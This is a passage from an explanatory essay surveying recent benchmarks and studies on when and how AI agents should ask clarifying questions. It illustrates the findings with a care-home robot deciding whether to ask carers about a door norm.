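Newer models do much better on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. It doesn't label its scores, but they appear to be the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Score |
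|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Opus 4.6 scored only 24% at launch, but the improvement is far too large for those changes to explain all of it. There is still room to improve, since Scale Labs lists top scores of about 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later version of the benchmark that supplied the coding tasks. A completion score also doesn't measure how many questions an agent needed to ask or how good they were.

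Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question about information it was missing, subtracted 0.1 for each other question, and added a bonus based on the share of the missing information it asked about. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. A copy trained only on database tasks also improved on coding tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about when it lacks information.

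### What agents gain by asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks that agents could mostly do already, creating 285 incomplete versions. They then compared agents that could ask a simulated user with agents that couldn't. These are the results for four models on 100 tasks that involve using various software tools:

| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Tasks completed without asking | Tasks completed with asking |
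|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 with fewer than half as many questions. On coding tasks, however, GPT-5.2's frequent questions helped. It asked in 81% of attempts, and its completion rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its completion rate did not rise.

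Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was. The gain in this table is in the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met:

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
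| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Earlier questions helped more than later ones. Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3. A short note about the user was enough to change how often the agent asked, so a care home could probably adjust its robot the same way. When the note described a very busy user, however, the agent missed some useful answers.

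*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents *DiscoBench*, a set of 211 research questions, written mainly in Chinese, that measures noticing a gap separately from asking well. At certain points in the research, a web search turns up several candidates or none. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but nearly 90% of them got it past the difficulty. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and about 61% of its questions did. Reminding the agents that a research question might be ambiguous made them much better at noticing when to ask, but on average raised their rate of correct final answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

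The agents did best when they searched first and then asked:

| What the agent did at an ambiguous point | How often it got past correctly |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Tao and colleagues suspect that the agents that kept searching had often seen several possible answers and still didn't ask. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the agents chose for themselves what to do. The simulated user also always had a clue that resolved the ambiguity, which a carer may not have. *InteractComp*, another test of search agents, similarly found that 17 models did poorly when they had to decide whether to ask and much better when they were given the missing context.

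### Knowing when to stop

Real people give vague answers, contradict themselves or refuse to say more. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated six such types of user in 6,120 short conversations and scored ten models on whether they chose correctly between asking again and answering. The models tended to answer too early, and most became less accurate after the first turn. GPT-4.1 made the right choice 78% of the time on the first turn and 56% on the third.

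The models had the opposite problem when users declined to clarify and wanted an answer anyway. They kept asking, so Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly in only 14.5% of those cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35.6%. A robot with this fault would keep asking a carer why the door stays shut after she had said she didn't know.

These are older models, and the problem looks fixable. Luo and colleagues split the decision into steps, including one where the model guesses what type of user it is talking to. With these steps, the small model Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly for 81.7% of the users who declined, up from 44.4%.

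*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) presents AskBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model asks too little or too much. Half of its 800 conversations begin with a question that lacks important details, such as the age and medical history of a patient with chest pain. In the other half, the user confidently states something false, which the model has to correct. The benchmark records whether the model dealt with every gap or error before answering, and whether it asked anything unnecessary afterwards.

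In training, the researchers deducted 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that missed every gap. A question earned 0.8 points if it covered some of the gaps and 1 if it covered all of them. This training made the model more accurate and its conversations more efficient. The false claims are also a useful test for the care home, where a carer might explain the door by pointing to a resident she doesn't know moved out last week.

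### When an answer comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the usefulness of an answer changes during a task. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and, instead of letting the agents ask questions, supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the task's usual number of steps. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models.

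Their reasoning was that an answer can't rescue work the agent has already committed to the wrong assumption:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of work already committed)

If a robot has done 60% of a job in a way that depends on a missing detail, learning that detail can be worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. Gulati and colleagues expected a missing goal (what the user wants produced) to affect nearly everything from the first step, and a missing input (such as which file to use) to affect only some steps.

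The table gives the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, software-tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, software-tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, coding tasks | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, coding tasks | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

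On the software-tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through helped very little. Even very late answers helped on the coding tasks, so the figures don't support the general claim in the paper's summary that an answer after the halfway point is worse than never asking. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be chance. That is probably why coding agents did better with an input supplied a tenth of the way through than with one they had from the start.

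In a separate study of 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through. That is much too late to ask about a missing goal. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking sooner and more often didn't guarantee a better result.

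### What a question takes from people

The users in all these tests are computer programs, which reply at once and stay helpful however many questions they get. Pu and colleagues note that questions interrupt real people, hold up the work until they reply, and wear away their trust if there are too many, but leave measuring these burdens to future work. In the door example, the 2 points for a permission question and 6 for a reason question are also only assumptions.

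The simplest burden of asking is time. A carer can say "yes" in a second, but explaining a norm might take a minute, and the robot may have to wait while she does.

Interruption is a separate burden, because a ten-second question can make someone lose her place in a much longer job. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people's performance depended on when they were interrupted. A question during the medicine round could therefore do more harm than the same question over tea.

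Staff get more annoyed as a robot's questions add up, even if each question would be reasonable on its own. Eventually they will avoid the robot or switch it off, and then it can't ask even the important questions.

The fourth burden falls on the answers. Someone who gets the same request every evening may start to approve it without listening. Suppose that on a hot evening a fraction h of the carer's answers to "May I prop this door open?" are automatic, so that she says "yes" even when the resident who wanders is the reason for shutting it. With the figures from the summer party, acting on her answer is worth

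0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × h × 100 = 7 − 30h

If a tenth of her answers are automatic, permission is worth 4 points instead of 7. If more than about 17% are automatic, permission is worth less than the 2 points lost by asking.

The robot may cause this decline by asking. Suppose each request makes the next answer 2 percentage points more likely to be automatic. Ten evenings of asking permission then yield 23 points instead of 50, and the tenth request does more harm than good. Asking for the reason once still yields 64 points if the carer answers correctly. The carer also can't answer an open question with an automatic "yes", although a carer in a hurry might say "safety" to almost any such question.

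### Who loses when a system asks little

The problem with asking as little as possible, which all this seems to favour, is that a system that doesn't ask has to fall back on what most people want.

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) work out the consequences in a simple model. Each user has yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups that tend to want opposite things. The system knows how common each group is, but not which one a user belongs to. It can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. The user gains a point for each correct guess, but nothing for a preference the system asked about.

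A robot might arrange evenings for 20 residents, each with ten preferences. Nineteen want the usual arrangement in every respect, and one wants the opposite in every respect. If the robot asks nothing and gives everyone the usual evening, nineteen get 10 points and one gets 0, for an average of 9.5. If it asks each resident one question, it can work out their other nine preferences, and everyone gets 9. A robot that maximizes the average will therefore ask nothing, and one resident will have every evening arranged against her wishes.

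Park and colleagues let the designer choose how much inequality matters, using a number γ:

welfare = average of (points to the power 1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, this is the plain average. As γ rises, low scores count for more. In the example, asking everyone becomes the better policy once γ passes about 0.5.

They also tried the idea on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The system had to work out each person's two favorites, and it lost 0.3 points for each question it asked. Asking four questions gave the highest average score. The best number rose to nine with γ at 5 and to all ten with γ at 10. The extra questions helped people with unusual tastes but left the average person slightly worse off.

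More questions aren't always fairer, though. In the first version of the model, the burden of answering a question equals the benefit of a correct guess, so anyone who has to answer all ten questions gets no net benefit. If the designer cares only about the worst-off person, the best policy in that version is to ask nobody anything. The fairness argument for asking therefore depends on keeping that burden small. The model also treats questions as equally burdensome for everyone, but they might be harder on a resident with poor hearing.

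The same problem arises with the norms of whole communities. If most care homes shut corridor doors because of noise, a robot that assumes noise is the reason will usually be right. But the homes where it is wrong may be the ones with a resident at risk.

### From missing details to reasons

Some of these findings should apply to questions about norms. A robot has to notice that it doesn't know a reason before it can ask for one, and being good at wording questions won't help it notice. It also needs to stop asking when a carer has nothing more to tell it.

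But a missing reason is harder to notice than a missing detail. HiL-Bench excludes any gap that doesn't prevent an agent from completing its task. A missing reason for shutting the corridor door wouldn't qualify, because the robot can shut it correctly on ordinary evenings without knowing why. Nothing goes wrong until the resident moves out or the kitchen closes. By then the robot may have followed the norm for months and have no particular cause to doubt itself.

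HiL-Bench also requires every gap to have exactly one correct answer, which the simulated person always knows. But carers may disagree about a norm, forget its purpose or invent one. Asking therefore probably helps more in these tests than it would when a robot asks carers for reasons.

In another respect, the tests undervalue reason questions. Each task starts afresh, so an answer counts as useful only if it helps with the current task. "Why do you shut this door?" would count as irrelevant on an ordinary evening, even if the answer guided the robot for years. Answering it takes the carer more effort than answering a permission question, but she may have to do it only once. An agent trained to avoid every question that doesn't help with the current task could learn never to ask for reasons.

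The best time to ask is different too. Learning a missing goal is most valuable in the first few steps of a task, whereas learning a reason keeps its value until the first time copying the staff would be a mistake. The robot can't predict when that will be, but it usually has some weeks to choose a good moment to ask.

### Ways to lighten the load

A robot can save up its questions and ask them together, but it should look around first, because many gaps become clear only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The robot also shouldn't squeeze all its questions into one sentence. *AskBench* gives the highest reward to a question that covers every gap at once, but Pu and colleagues count compound questions as a fault, and found them to be the most common one. Three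 short questions in one sitting would interrupt a carer once and still be easy to answer.

The robot can also wait until somebody is free. If asking for a reason at the shift handover reduced the burden from 6 points to 4, it would become a better choice than asking permission after two hot evenings instead of three. On the evening of the party, the robot could ask permission, which is quick, and ask for the reason at the next handover. Telling the carer what it is unsure about should also help, since this lowered people's workload when they taught a robot arm.

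Reading the home's documents first may make some questions unnecessary and others more precise. In Tao and colleagues' tests, agents that searched and then asked did far better than those that only searched. If the robot finds a fire plan that mentions the corridor, it can ask the manager whether the door still holds back smoke. If it finds two conflicting explanations in the files, it should ask, because another search is unlikely to settle the matter.

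Finally, the robot should keep the answers. This is more useful for norms than for personal preferences, because one carer's explanation can spare all her colleagues the same question. The robot should record who gave the reason, when they gave it, and what would make it out of date, such as the resident moving away. It should also spread its questions around. Otherwise, the carer who always answers patiently will get most of them, and the robot will learn the home's norms mainly from her.
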